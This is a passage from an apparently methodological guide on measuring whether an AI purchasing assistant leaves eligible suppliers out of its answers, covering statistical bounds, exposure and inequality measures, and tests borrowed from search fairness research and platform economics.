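Medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial has a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. With 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The more familiar margin of error, based on $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ where $\bar{s}$ is the observed rate, is useless here because it is zero when $\bar{s}$ is zero, which would wrongly imply that the shop can never appear.

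The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of one question aren't, because an assistant that leaves out the fifth shop once will probably leave it out again when asked the same question. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by the "design effect", $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of times each question is asked and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same question. A $\rho$ of 0 means that the choice of question doesn't affect whether the shop appears, while a $\rho$ of 1 means that the question fully determines it, so repeats add no information.

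For 30 questions asked ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. The table shows other ways to allocate the runs at the same correlation.

| Questions | Times each | Total runs | Effective runs | Upper bound on surface rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
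| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |

The last row has ten times as many runs as the row above it and hardly improves the bound. New questions are worth far more than repeats. (The correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the spread of an average and not the chance of a zero, but it is good enough for planning.)

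The tester has to estimate the correlation from options that do appear, because the missing shop's results are all zeros and contain no information about it. Suppose another small shop appears in 10% of all runs, but when it appears in one run of a question, it appears in 55% of the other runs of that question. Its correlation is $(0.55 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.5$. Options that appear only occasionally are the best ones to use, because a market leader may behave quite differently from a shop near the cutoff. If the estimates vary, the cautious choice is one of the higher ones.

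Borrowing a correlation value from another field is risky. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but those values are for groups of students, who differ from one another far more than repeats of an identical question do. Different wordings of the same need can also be correlated, so if the 30 questions are ten needs in three wordings each, it is safer to treat the test as having ten groups.

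A few repeats are still needed to estimate the correlation, and they help to measure options that appear only some of the time. In Miller's example, asking every question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Two or three repeats of at least 50 questions is a reasonable starting point, since *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard corrections. For fewer groups, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that treats each group's success rate as a separate unknown. In its simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

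### Testing 200 suppliers at once

A bound that works for one supplier can mislead when the deployer applies it to a long list. Suppose that 200 eligible shops each have a true surface rate of 1%. The probability that any one of them is missing from 300 independent runs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, so about ten of the 200 will be missing by chance. Somebody who looks only at those ten may start looking for a cause, although the assistant treats all 200 identically. If the 300 runs are 30 questions asked ten times each, the runs are not independent, and the number missing by chance is nearer a hundred.

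One remedy is a stricter threshold. To be 95% confident that every missing shop has a rate below 1%, the deployer can divide the 5% error allowance among the 200 shops, which raises the requirement from about 300 independent runs to about 825. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the shops flagged. Any correction has to cover every shop in the test. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to all the comparisons, not only those a user might be tempted to report.

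A second test is often simpler. The deployer runs 300 new questions and checks the shops that were missing the first time. Of the ten that were missing by chance, on average only one in twenty will be missing again, so a shop missing from both tests deserves attention.

A supplier that tests only itself avoids most of this problem if it fixes the questions in advance and reports every run. But if it decided to test because it had already noticed that it was missing from an assistant's answers, those answers don't count as evidence, because many suppliers check themselves now and then, and the ones left out by chance are the most likely to investigate.

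### Would more runs find the rest?

Suppose the test of 200 shops has turned up 60 of them. The other 140 may be out of the assistant's reach, or the test may have been too short. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species in a forest, and the statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a partial answer. Its logic is that if many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. The estimate is

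$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number seen, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. If 12 of the 60 shops appeared once and 6 appeared twice, the estimate is $60 + 144/12 = 72$. At least about 12 of the missing shops are therefore probably within reach. A version that corrects for bias in small samples, which *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also describes, gives about 69.

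The figure of 72 is a lower bound, so some of the other 128 shops may be reachable but have very low surface rates. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the estimator to lost medieval literature, argues that a reliable minimum is more useful than an inaccurate best guess. To decide whether to do more runs, the deployer can also divide the 12 single sightings by the total number of sightings. If the 60 shops appeared 600 times in all, the result is 2%, so only about one in fifty further sightings would be of a new shop, and more runs of the same kind would be a slow way to find the rest.

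Repeats also distort this estimate. A shop that one question brought up ten times looks common, even though a slightly different set of questions would have missed it. It is better to count the questions for which each shop appeared, not the runs. Misread names have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate, because a naming error usually creates a shop that appears exactly once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* covers the same problem in biology, where the errors come from DNA sequencing. If 4 of the 12 shops seen only once were mistakes, correcting them would lower the estimate from 72 to about 61, so someone should check all 12 by hand.

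The estimate also applies only to the questions and settings in the test. A shop that never appears in answers about "precision machining" might be listed first in answers about "stainless valve bodies", and more runs of the old questions would not reveal this.

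## Measuring how much exposure each option gets

After a test, the deployer knows in how many runs the search returned each eligible shop, or the answer mentioned or recommended it. With 200 shops, someone has to summarize those counts in a few figures. The obvious measures show how concentrated the exposure is, but they can be almost the same whether or not any shop is left out.

### Two assistants with nearly the same Gini coefficient

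Suppose ten suppliers are eligible to meet the same need. A tester runs two assistants 100 times each, and both name three suppliers per run, so each assistant makes 300 mentions.

| | Mentions of the ten suppliers, from most to least |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 90, 80, 60, 40, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Assistant B | 100, 100, 65, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

The basic measure is each supplier's surface rate at a given stage:

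$$s_i = \frac{\text{relevant runs in which option } i \text{ appears}}{\text{all relevant runs}}$$

Assistant A's third supplier has a mention rate of 60%. The surface rate is the only measure here that shows which supplier is missing, but it doesn't reflect the order of the names.

The never-surfaced share is the proportion of the eligible set $E$ with a surface rate of zero:

$$N_0 = \frac{|\{i \in E : s_i = 0\}|}{|E|}$$

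The never-surfaced share is 40% for A and zero for B. This is the most direct measure of exclusion, but it depends heavily on the length of the test, because a supplier counts as surfaced after a single mention. If the test of B had only 20 independent runs, each of its seven small suppliers would have a 36% chance of never being mentioned, and the never-surfaced share would average 25%. A second figure is therefore useful, such as the share of suppliers with a surface rate below 10%. That share is 40% for A and 70% for B, so B isn't obviously the better assistant for small suppliers.

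Catalogue coverage is the share of all options in the catalogue that appear at least once. It is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which options are eligible, but it can't distinguish options that were wrongly left out from those that were rightly left out. In the earlier example, 60 of 200 eligible shops appeared, so the never-surfaced share was 70%. If those 200 belong to a database of 300 shops, and no ineligible shop appeared, coverage is 20%, but the assistant was right to leave out 100 of the 240 missing shops.

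The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every pair of options:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of mentions of option $i$, $n$ is the number of eligible options and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of mentions. The measure is 0 if all options get the same number of mentions and approaches 1 if one option gets them all. The effective number of options is easier to interpret. It is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is option $i$'s share of all mentions. A value of 4 means the mentions are as concentrated as if four options shared them equally.

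| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-surfaced share | 40% | 0% |
| Share with a surface rate below 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Effective number of options | 4.5 | 3.7 |

A never names four of the ten suppliers, but it spreads exposure among the other six more evenly than B, which concentrates on three suppliers and gives the other seven very little. As a result, the Gini coefficients are nearly equal, and the effective number of suppliers makes A look better. A concentration index therefore can't detect exclusion by itself.

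The effective number ignores missing options because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. If 400 more eligible suppliers existed and A never named any of them, its effective number would still be 4.5. The Gini coefficient accounts for missing options only if the tester includes them. It falls from 0.60 to 0.33 when calculated for A's six visible suppliers alone. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and reported a Gini coefficient of 0.68 across the web domains they cited. That figure does not account for domains that the engines never cited.

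The Gini coefficient also has a narrower range than it seems. An answer can name each supplier only once, so the most unequal result possible here, three suppliers with 100 mentions each, gives 0.70. An assistant that picked three of the ten suppliers at random would still score roughly 0.26 after ten runs and 0.08 after a hundred.

### Retrievability

Researchers who study search engines have measured the exposure of documents for much longer than anyone has measured the exposure of suppliers. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, argued that a search system's effectiveness doesn't describe it well enough, because the system also determines which documents people can get at in the first place. They give the formula in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a companion paper that they put online in 2024:

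$$A(d) = \sum_{q \in Q} o_q \, f(c_{dq}, \theta)$$

For each query $q$ in a large set $Q$, $o_q$ is the likelihood that somebody will ask it and $c_{dq}$ is the rank of document $d$ in the results. In the simpler version, $f$ is 1 if the document ranks within a cutoff and 0 otherwise. If the likelihoods add up to 1, the measure is the same as the retrieval surface rate, except that common queries count for more. This weighting is useful for suppliers because a shop that appears only in answers to rare queries could have a decent unweighted surface rate even though most buyers never see it.

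The other version replaces the cutoff with $1/c_{dq}^{\beta}$, so a document counts for less the lower it ranks. This suits a person scrolling through results, but a cutoff better matches an assistant's top-k retrieval.

Neither version accounts for relevance, so unequal retrievability isn't necessarily a fault. Azzopardi and Vinay point out that it may be right to make spam hard to reach. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, compared settings of three search methods on three news collections and found that the better-performing settings tended to make relevant documents more retrievable than irrelevant ones. They expect this to raise the Gini coefficient. A deployer that tried to minimise the coefficient could therefore make its search worse.

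Measuring within one need at a time removes part of this problem. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran 101,093 real search queries against 8.8 million passages with five search methods. Over the whole collection, the SPLADE method had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.39. The researchers then sorted the queries into 5,000 topics, calculated a coefficient for each and averaged them. On that measure SPLADE was the most unequal of the five, and Mono-T5, which had a higher coefficient over the whole collection, was the most even. For the pump manufacturer, a coefficient across its whole supplier database would mostly show that it buys more machining than catering. A separate figure for each need is more informative, and an average shouldn't replace these figures because it can hide one badly served need.

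### Allowing for the order of the names

A supplier at the top of an answer probably gets more attention than one at the bottom. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) define exposure as the attention an item can expect, given the probability $P_{i,j}$ that item $i$ appears at position $j$ and the fraction $v_j$ of users who look at that position:

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{i,j}\, v_j, \quad \text{usually with } v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

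In a three-name answer, the positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and changing the base of the logarithm only rescales them. A supplier that is always third has the same exposure as one that is first in half of the runs and absent from the rest, so this measure should supplement the surface rate.

The weights are also a guess about how people read. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each position gets half the attention of the one above, which makes third place worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually unusual items attract more attention than their position predicts, so even good weights for a plain list can fail if one item stands out. An answer that describes its third supplier as the best value could well have the same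 effect. Until someone measures how buyers read these answers, it is safer to calculate exposure with two sets of weights and check whether the conclusion changes.

### How much exposure an option should get

Measuring shows how much exposure each option received, but calling the result unfair requires a target to compare it with, and researchers disagree about the right one.

Equal exposure is the simplest target. With three names per run, each of the ten suppliers would get 30 mentions in 100 runs. Singh and Joachims illustrate its appeal with six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. They state that the women then get 30% less exposure, but their formula gives an average of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45% less. In their experiment with near-identical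 applicants, giving the two groups equal exposure lowered ranking quality for employers by only about 0.4% on a standard measure. But when the researchers cut the women's scores to between 0.01 and 0.03, equal exposure still produced the same ranking, and roughly every second result was almost useless.

Giving options exposure in proportion to their merit avoids that outcome. If one of the ten suppliers has a merit of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.8, the best supplier should get about 33 mentions and the others about 30 each. Always listing the best three would give the best supplier 100 mentions and leave seven suppliers with none, because of a difference in merit that may be no more than measurement error. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) treats proportional exposure as a value judgement about what items "deserve".

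Sharing mentions in proportion to merit can also serve the buyer poorly. If three suppliers have a merit of 0.9 and seven have 0.1, the weak seven should together get about 62 of the 300 mentions under this rule, even though every answer has room for all three good suppliers.

Diaz and colleagues propose a compromise, in which better items always come first but items of the same relevance grade get equal exposure over repeated answers to the same question. One fixed ranking can't achieve this, because somebody always has to be first, so the ideal system shuffles equally good items. If two suppliers are equally good and second place is worth half of first, shuffling gives each of them an exposure of 0.75 instead of 1 and 0.5. To score a real system, the researchers compare its vector of exposures $\epsilon$ with the ideal vector $\epsilon^*$:

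$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon^*\|^2 = \|\epsilon\|^2 - 2\,\epsilon^{\mathsf T}\epsilon^* + \|\epsilon^*\|^2$$

The first term rises as exposure becomes more concentrated, and the product in the second rises as more of the exposure goes to relevant items. In the researchers' experiments, more shuffling generally lowered both. This method suits assistants because their answers already vary from run to run. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a search competition whose organisers had to ask entrants for several rankings per query to apply the method.

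But the total can still hide exclusion. Suppose all ten suppliers are equally good and every name in an answer gets the same attention, so each supplier's ideal exposure is 0.3. Assistant A's distance from the ideal is 1.12 and B's is 1.54, so A again scores better even though it leaves out four suppliers. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the total can be similar whether the deviation is spread across items of equal relevance or falls on only a few of them.

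A minimum level of exposure for each eligible option addresses exclusion directly. Singh and Joachims describe earlier work that required a minimum share of places for a protected group, and the same idea can apply to single suppliers, for instance by requiring a surface rate of at least 5%. B meets that minimum and A doesn't. However, a minimum uses up places. If 200 shops are eligible and an answer names four, a minimum mention rate of 1% takes up two of the four places in the average answer. If the search returns fifty shops, the same minimum at the retrieval stage takes up two of the fifty places.

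For silent exclusion, a minimum at retrieval is probably the most defensible of these targets. It gives every eligible shop an occasional chance to be compared with the others, has little downside for the buyer, and doesn't require anyone to score merit. Merit-based targets are a problem here because the estimate of merit often comes from the system being tested. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevance of each item is known. If the database lists the wrong state for the fifth shop, the system will estimate its merit as close to zero, and a merit-based measure will then count its absence as fair. A minimum also has limits, since a shop that reaches the model once in a hundred runs is still excluded almost every time.

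### When a model writes the answer

An assistant's model stands between the search results and the buyer, so exposure to the model and exposure to the buyer are separate quantities.

A supplier can appear in the sources an AI assistant uses and still be left out of its answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that only 8.3% of the brands in the pool of cited sources appeared in the answers. Of the retrieved sources that contained contact information, 12.4% contributed it to the answer. The length of a source may also matter. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) measured how evenly AI summaries draw on the sources they cite, and found that short sources were under-represented by 13.4 percentage points in Search GPT and 17.7 in Google's AI Overviews. This may put a small shop with a one-page website at a disadvantage, though the paper notes that a source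 may be under-represented because it is redundant or less relevant.

Conversely, some sources shape an answer without getting credit. An answer could recommend four shops but take its advice on what to look for in a contractor from the fifth shop's guide to machining stainless steel. Citations won't reliably reveal this, because they need not list every page behind an answer, as *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) notes. For the same reason, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures how often a system selects a page separately from how much the page appears to influence the answer.

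An answer can also mention a supplier only as an unfavorable comparison, as in "Unlike Shop F, these four are certified." The mention rate counts this as a success, although it may harm Shop F more than leaving it out would. Only the recommendation rate excludes such mentions, and to calculate it properly, a person has to read the answers or check a model's reading of them.

Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, adapted expected exposure to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. They assume that the model gives equal attention to all top-k items and none to the rest. If $m$ items are useful and $m$ is larger than $k$, each useful item should therefore reach the model in $k/m$ of the runs. They concede that the assumption becomes less accurate as models receive longer inputs.

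They also measure "attributed exposure", the share of runs in which an item supports the final answer. A second model judges this by checking whether the answer follows from the item's text. Across twelve systems and seven tasks, more even retrieval generally led to more even attribution. Items retrieved equally often could still differ in attributed exposure, particularly when few of the retrieved items were useful and the model relied on a handful of them.

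This check doesn't work directly on a short list of suppliers, because no single shop's web page can support an answer that names four shops. A tester would have to split the answer into separate claims and check each one. Even when a page supports a claim, the model may have taken the fact from another page.

### Exposure, utility and attribution in one study

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, measured three quantities for groups of documents. A group's exposure is the average number of its documents that reach the model, with every retrieved document counting as 1 whatever its rank. Its attribution is the average number that support the answer, according to the same kind of check that Kim and Diaz used. Its utility depends on how much each document improves the answer:

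$$u(d) = \max(E_2 - E_1,\ 0)$$

$E_1$ is the model's accuracy without any documents, and $E_2$ is its accuracy with only document $d$. A document that makes the answer worse gets a score of zero instead of a negative one. The researchers then convert each quantity into shares, so a group might have 40% of the exposure but only 10% of the attribution.

The study used Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history, grouped by popularity, age of the topic, age of the article and first letter of the title. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, given ten documents found by one of three search methods. Accuracy was the overlap with the real text, on a 100-point scale.

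Retrieval raised average accuracy, but in most cases it also widened the gaps between groups. For articles on geography, the gap between the best- and worst-served popularity groups rose from 8.3 points to 20.8 when Gemma received documents from a keyword search. In one test of military history titles, however, retrieval cut a gap from 10.8 points to 1.6. Groups with more exposure, utility and attribution often had more accurate answers, but some of the correlations were negative. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups that started with poor answers had more room to improve.

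These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only four points, one for each group in a category. The study also tests whether questions about unpopular subjects get worse answers, not whether unpopular suppliers get left out. Its three measures are more useful for procurement than its results. They can distinguish a shop that reaches the model but rarely influences the answer (high exposure, low attribution) from one that never reaches the model (no exposure). Utility is the hardest to apply because it requires a correct answer for comparison, and a request for good machine shops seldom has one.

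### Which measures to report together

The choice of measures depends on what data the tester can see. Suppliers can sometimes see more data about ordinary web search than about an assistant. For example, *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content* (Jahani et al., 2024) used real queries to measure how retrievable a library's content was in Google.

| Report together | Access needed |
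| --- | --- |
| Mention rate and recommendation rate for each option, with the number of questions and runs | The assistant's answers |
| Never-surfaced share, share below a low threshold, and Gini coefficient or effective number, for each need | The answers and an eligible set fixed beforehand |
| Rank-discounted exposure under two sets of weights | The answers, with the order of names |
| Retrieval rate for each option and catalogue coverage | Logs of retrieved results and the full catalogue |
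| Attributed exposure, alongside the retrieval rate | The retrieved texts and the answers |
| Utility | The ability to rerun the model with one document at a time, and questions with known answers |

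## Judging whether an absence is unjustified when there is no correct answer

Suppose the fifth shop has a mention rate of zero over 300 different questions. The assistant clearly leaves it out, but the shop may be a worse fit than the four it names. Ground truth, an agreed correct answer to score the output against, would settle whether the exclusion is justified. Such an answer exists for the height of the main office building, but not for a list of machine shops to ask for quotes. Two experienced buyers would probably write different lists, and the manufacturer's order history covers only the shops it has used.

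A tester can still look for patterns that a sound selection wouldn't produce. Each method relies on an assumption that can fail.

### Changing one detail of a record

In a paired test, the tester makes two versions of a supplier's record that differ in one detail, such as the firm's name, age or region, or the language of its description. If that detail shouldn't matter, the assistant should name both versions equally often. A deployer can run this test in a copy of its database, loading one version at a time so that the two don't compete with each other.

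Suppose the pump manufacturer takes the record of a small shop that the assistant occasionally names and makes two versions of it, one giving 1985 as the founding year and the other 2023. It then asks the assistant the same 300 questions with each version.

| | 2023 version named | 2023 version not named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 version named | 40 | 31 |
| 1985 version not named | 9 | 220 |

For 260 questions, the two versions had the same result. The other 40 are the discordant pairs, and they should split about evenly if the founding year makes no difference. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

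$$\chi^2 = \frac{(31-9)^2}{31+9} = \frac{484}{40} = 12.1$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and one of 12.1 or higher in about one test in 2,000. The evidence of a difference is therefore strong, but the difference is modest, with a mention rate of 23.7% for the older version and 16.3% for the newer one. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, so repeats of one question shouldn't count as separate pairs.

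Published experiments have found much larger effects. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, review count and ingredients. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues swapped the website labels on pairs of search results. In shopping tasks, a model was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose a product when its label named a site the model favoured than when it named a site the model avoided.

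These choices are unjustified only if the detail behind them is irrelevant. A founding year may indicate financial stability, and a region affects freight costs. Choosing a familiar brand is a reasonable way to break a tie, so the 670 trials don't show that familiarity outweighs quality. Some preferences track expertise. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models picked papers labelled with a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. A deployer should therefore write down which details may count before it runs the test.

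Paired tests are also uninformative when the assistant never names either version of the fifth shop's record, because there are no discordant pairs. The example therefore uses a shop that sometimes appears. The result shows how the assistant treats young firms, but someone still has to establish whether that is why the fifth shop is missing.

### A better option is missing

One shop dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion the buyer stated and better on at least one. If an assistant regularly names the dominated shop and omits the dominating one, swapping them would improve its lists. Recognizing this doesn't require knowing the best possible list or deciding how much a week's delay is worth in dollars. The limit of four names doesn't justify the omission either, because the swap leaves the length unchanged.

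Allouah and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their mock store, using listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. When one listing cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 missed it 15.1% of the time. Errors were less common with newer models and larger gaps, and missing a 1% discount does little harm.

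The results from Song and colleagues are more worrying, because the agents often chose items that met fewer of the buyer's requirements. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of items from the same list of results, where one item met exactly one more of the stated requirements than the other. They rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position, and counted only cases in which the agent selected one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better item from an avoided one, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. A good machine shop whose only listing is on a directory that models avoid could lose work in the same way.

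The test assumes that the stated criteria are complete and the records accurate. A shop that looks better on price, distance and certification may have a reputation for late delivery that appears in no database. Dominance is also rare when there are many criteria. If the criteria are unrelated, one of two randomly chosen shops will beat the other on all five criteria about 6% of the time, and on all ten about 0.2% of the time. The absences the test finds are hard to defend, but it will miss most of the unjustified ones.

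### Asking other assistants and human buyers

If two other assistants regularly name the fifth shop for the same questions, its absence from the manufacturer's assistant needs explaining. The deployer can also try another search tool, or ask buyers who haven't seen the assistant's answers to write their own lists. Assistants often disagree, so the comparison should use how often the shop appears across many questions.

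The method works only to the extent that the systems fail for different reasons. Suppose three assistants each overlook a good shop 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But if all three depend on one directory that doesn't list the shop, they will all overlook it.

AI models share many preferences. Of the twelve websites that appeared most often in the searches by Song and colleagues, only two were favoured by one model and avoided by another. Khan and colleagues found that rankings were strongly correlated among models with strong preferences, and suggest that overlapping training data from the web may be the reason. Human buyers have other sources of knowledge, such as trade fairs and past orders, but they too know established firms best.

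A shop's absence from every system's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that it is a poor fit. Agreement between systems isn't proof of bias either, because good shops should come up in several of them. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* compares how often three systems name the same leading brand with how often they would do so by chance. This can show agreement above chance, but not whether the systems agree because they judge well or because they overlook the same alternatives.

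### Blind judging

Another approach is a blind comparison of omitted and named shops. The tester pairs them at random, removes names and web addresses, shuffles the order, and asks an expert or an AI model which shop in each pair better meets the buyer's need. If the judge prefers the omitted shop about half the time, the assistant's selection adds little by that judge's standards. If the judge prefers it only 10% of the time, most of the absences are probably justified, though the assistant may still have omitted an excellent shop.

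Khan and colleagues found that telling an AI judge to disregard the source was largely ineffective, so the tester has to remove the source's name. Song and colleagues removed it for their judge, which checked each requirement separately against an item's title and text. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.65–0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.67–0.72. The AI judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, which still leaves much room for dispute over close cases.

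A blind judge sees only the shops' records, so it may mark down the fifth shop for not listing a lead time on its web page when a competitor does. Preconceptions also have more influence when facts are missing. When Song and colleagues added the same price to two product descriptions that had lacked one, five models chose the item from the favoured site 3 to 28 percentage points less often. The tester should therefore get any missing facts from the shops before the judging starts. In a small trade, human experts may also recognise a shop from its list of machines, even if its name is hidden.

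### Two tests from economics

Economists who study whether platforms favour certain products also have no correct ranking to compare against. In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if it places one set of products higher than would best serve consumers and sellers, and they compare two ways to detect this bias.

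The "conditioning on observables" test checks whether products with the same visible traits get different ranks:

$$r_j = X_j\lambda + \alpha p_j + \psi D_j + \nu_j$$

Here $r_j$ is product $j$'s rank, $X_j$ its visible traits, $p_j$ its price and $\nu_j$ whatever is left unexplained. $D_j$ is 1 if the product belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, so $\psi$ is how many positions the group's products rank above or below comparable products. A tester of assistants could use the surface rate instead of rank. But $\psi$ also picks up traits that the researcher can't see. If small shops deliver late more often and the data don't include delivery, a fair ranking will look biased against them.

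The outcome-based test starts from sales. If a platform holds small sellers to a higher standard, the few that reach third place will be better than the other products in third place, and will outsell them:

$$\ln q_j = \mu_r + \beta \ln p_j + \theta D_j + \eta_j$$

In this equation $q_j$ is the quantity sold, $\mu_r$ is the usual level of sales at rank $r$ and $\eta_j$ is again the unexplained part. A positive $\theta$ means the group sells more than its rank predicts, so the platform probably ranks it too low. The researcher doesn't need data on every trait, because buyers respond to traits that the researcher can't see. But the test assumes that a better position raises sales equally for both groups.

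Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets with a trait hidden from the researcher. The test on visible traits was right in 78% of cases, and the outcome test in 98%. When there was no bias, the test on visible traits correctly found none only 13% of the time. The simulations were bound to favour the outcome test somewhat, because it is designed to deal with hidden traits.

The tests can contradict each other on real data. Both suggested favouritism in Amazon's daily e-book deals, where Amazon's own titles had ranks 23.6% better than comparable books and sold about half as many copies as other books at the same rank. The tests disagreed about new songs on Spotify. Songs from major labels ranked 1.2 positions better than their traits warranted, which suggests favouritism, but they had 44% more streams than other songs at the same rank, which suggests the opposite. Reimers and Waldfogel prefer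 the outcome test. However, major labels also promote songs outside Spotify, so those songs' streams may depend less on playlist position, which would violate the test's assumption.

### Amazon's brands as a worked case

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, applied the test on visible traits to Amazon's own brands. They used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw, which gave them 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Within a search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.16 positions closer to the top than other products. Controlling for visible traits (relevance to the search, availability, reviews, price and delivery) cut the gap by more than a third, to 3.84 positions. With the same controls, sponsored products appeared 6.55 positions closer to the top.

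To test whether shoppers' preference for well-known brands explained the gap, Farronato and colleagues added a marker for 86 such brands, including Duracell and Heinz. The gap hardly changed. They acknowledge that it could still come from information that only Amazon has, such as how often people click on a product and then buy it.

*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) found a much larger gap of 24 positions in over 8 million results, controlling only for basic traits. A tester who studies an assistant this way should report how the gap changes as each control is added, because the final number depends so much on the choice of controls.

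Farronato and colleagues also note that they studied only the products that appeared in the results. They didn't investigate whether Amazon favours its own brands when deciding which products to show at all, which is the decision that matters for the fifth shop.

### Giving absent options a random chance

The outcome test can't be used to judge whether a shop's absence is unjustified. A shop the assistant never names has no rank and no sales through the assistant, so an excellent shop and a poor one both have zero orders. At best, the deployer can test similar shops that the assistant occasionally names. If those do better than their rank predicts, the assistant may be holding the whole group to too high a standard, but this is weak evidence about any one shop that never appears.

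Randomised insertion provides outcome data for shops that the assistant normally leaves out. In a small share of answers, the deployer gives one place to an eligible shop drawn at random from this group. Because chance decides when the shop appears, the assistant's assessment of it can't distort the comparison. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) describes random exposure as one way to estimate what would happen under a different ranking. Expedia did something similar when it randomised the order of hotels in 121,545 of the 399,342 searches in a 2013 dataset, which let Reimers and Waldfogel separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its appeal. *Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their List* (2020) used the Expedia experiment to compare how well the random and non-random orderings served consumers.

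The deployer can add a shop to the retrieved results to learn whether the model would name it if the search found it, or add it to the answer to learn how buyers respond. The second test works only if the added shop takes the same position as the shop it replaces and has a description in the same style.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose inserted shops get quote requests in 24 of 400 answers, and the shops that normally hold the place get them in 20 of 400. The difference is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three points either way, which is too small to show that either group gets more requests. Even this test takes 800 questions, and few purchasing departments ask that many of this kind in a year. Quote requests also reflect the buyer's own preferences, and buyers may avoid unfamiliar names just as models do.

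A purchasing department can do better by inviting one randomly chosen absent shop to quote each time it buys. A quote gives a price and a lead time, so it provides much more information than a click. If five shops quote, including the invited one, and it is as good as the others, it should submit the best offer about one time in five. Over 50 purchases, that would be about ten wins, and only one or two would be good evidence that the assistant was right to leave these shops out. The evidence applies to the absent shops as a group, and gathering it requires them to spend time preparing quotes.

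### From different treatment to harm

Even if these tests show that the assistant holds small shops to a higher standard, they don't establish that anyone is worse off. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) separates four empirical questions about recommendations on digital platforms: how visible each option is and how this affects choices; what would have happened otherwise; what drives the different treatment; and whether the treatment causes the suspected harm.

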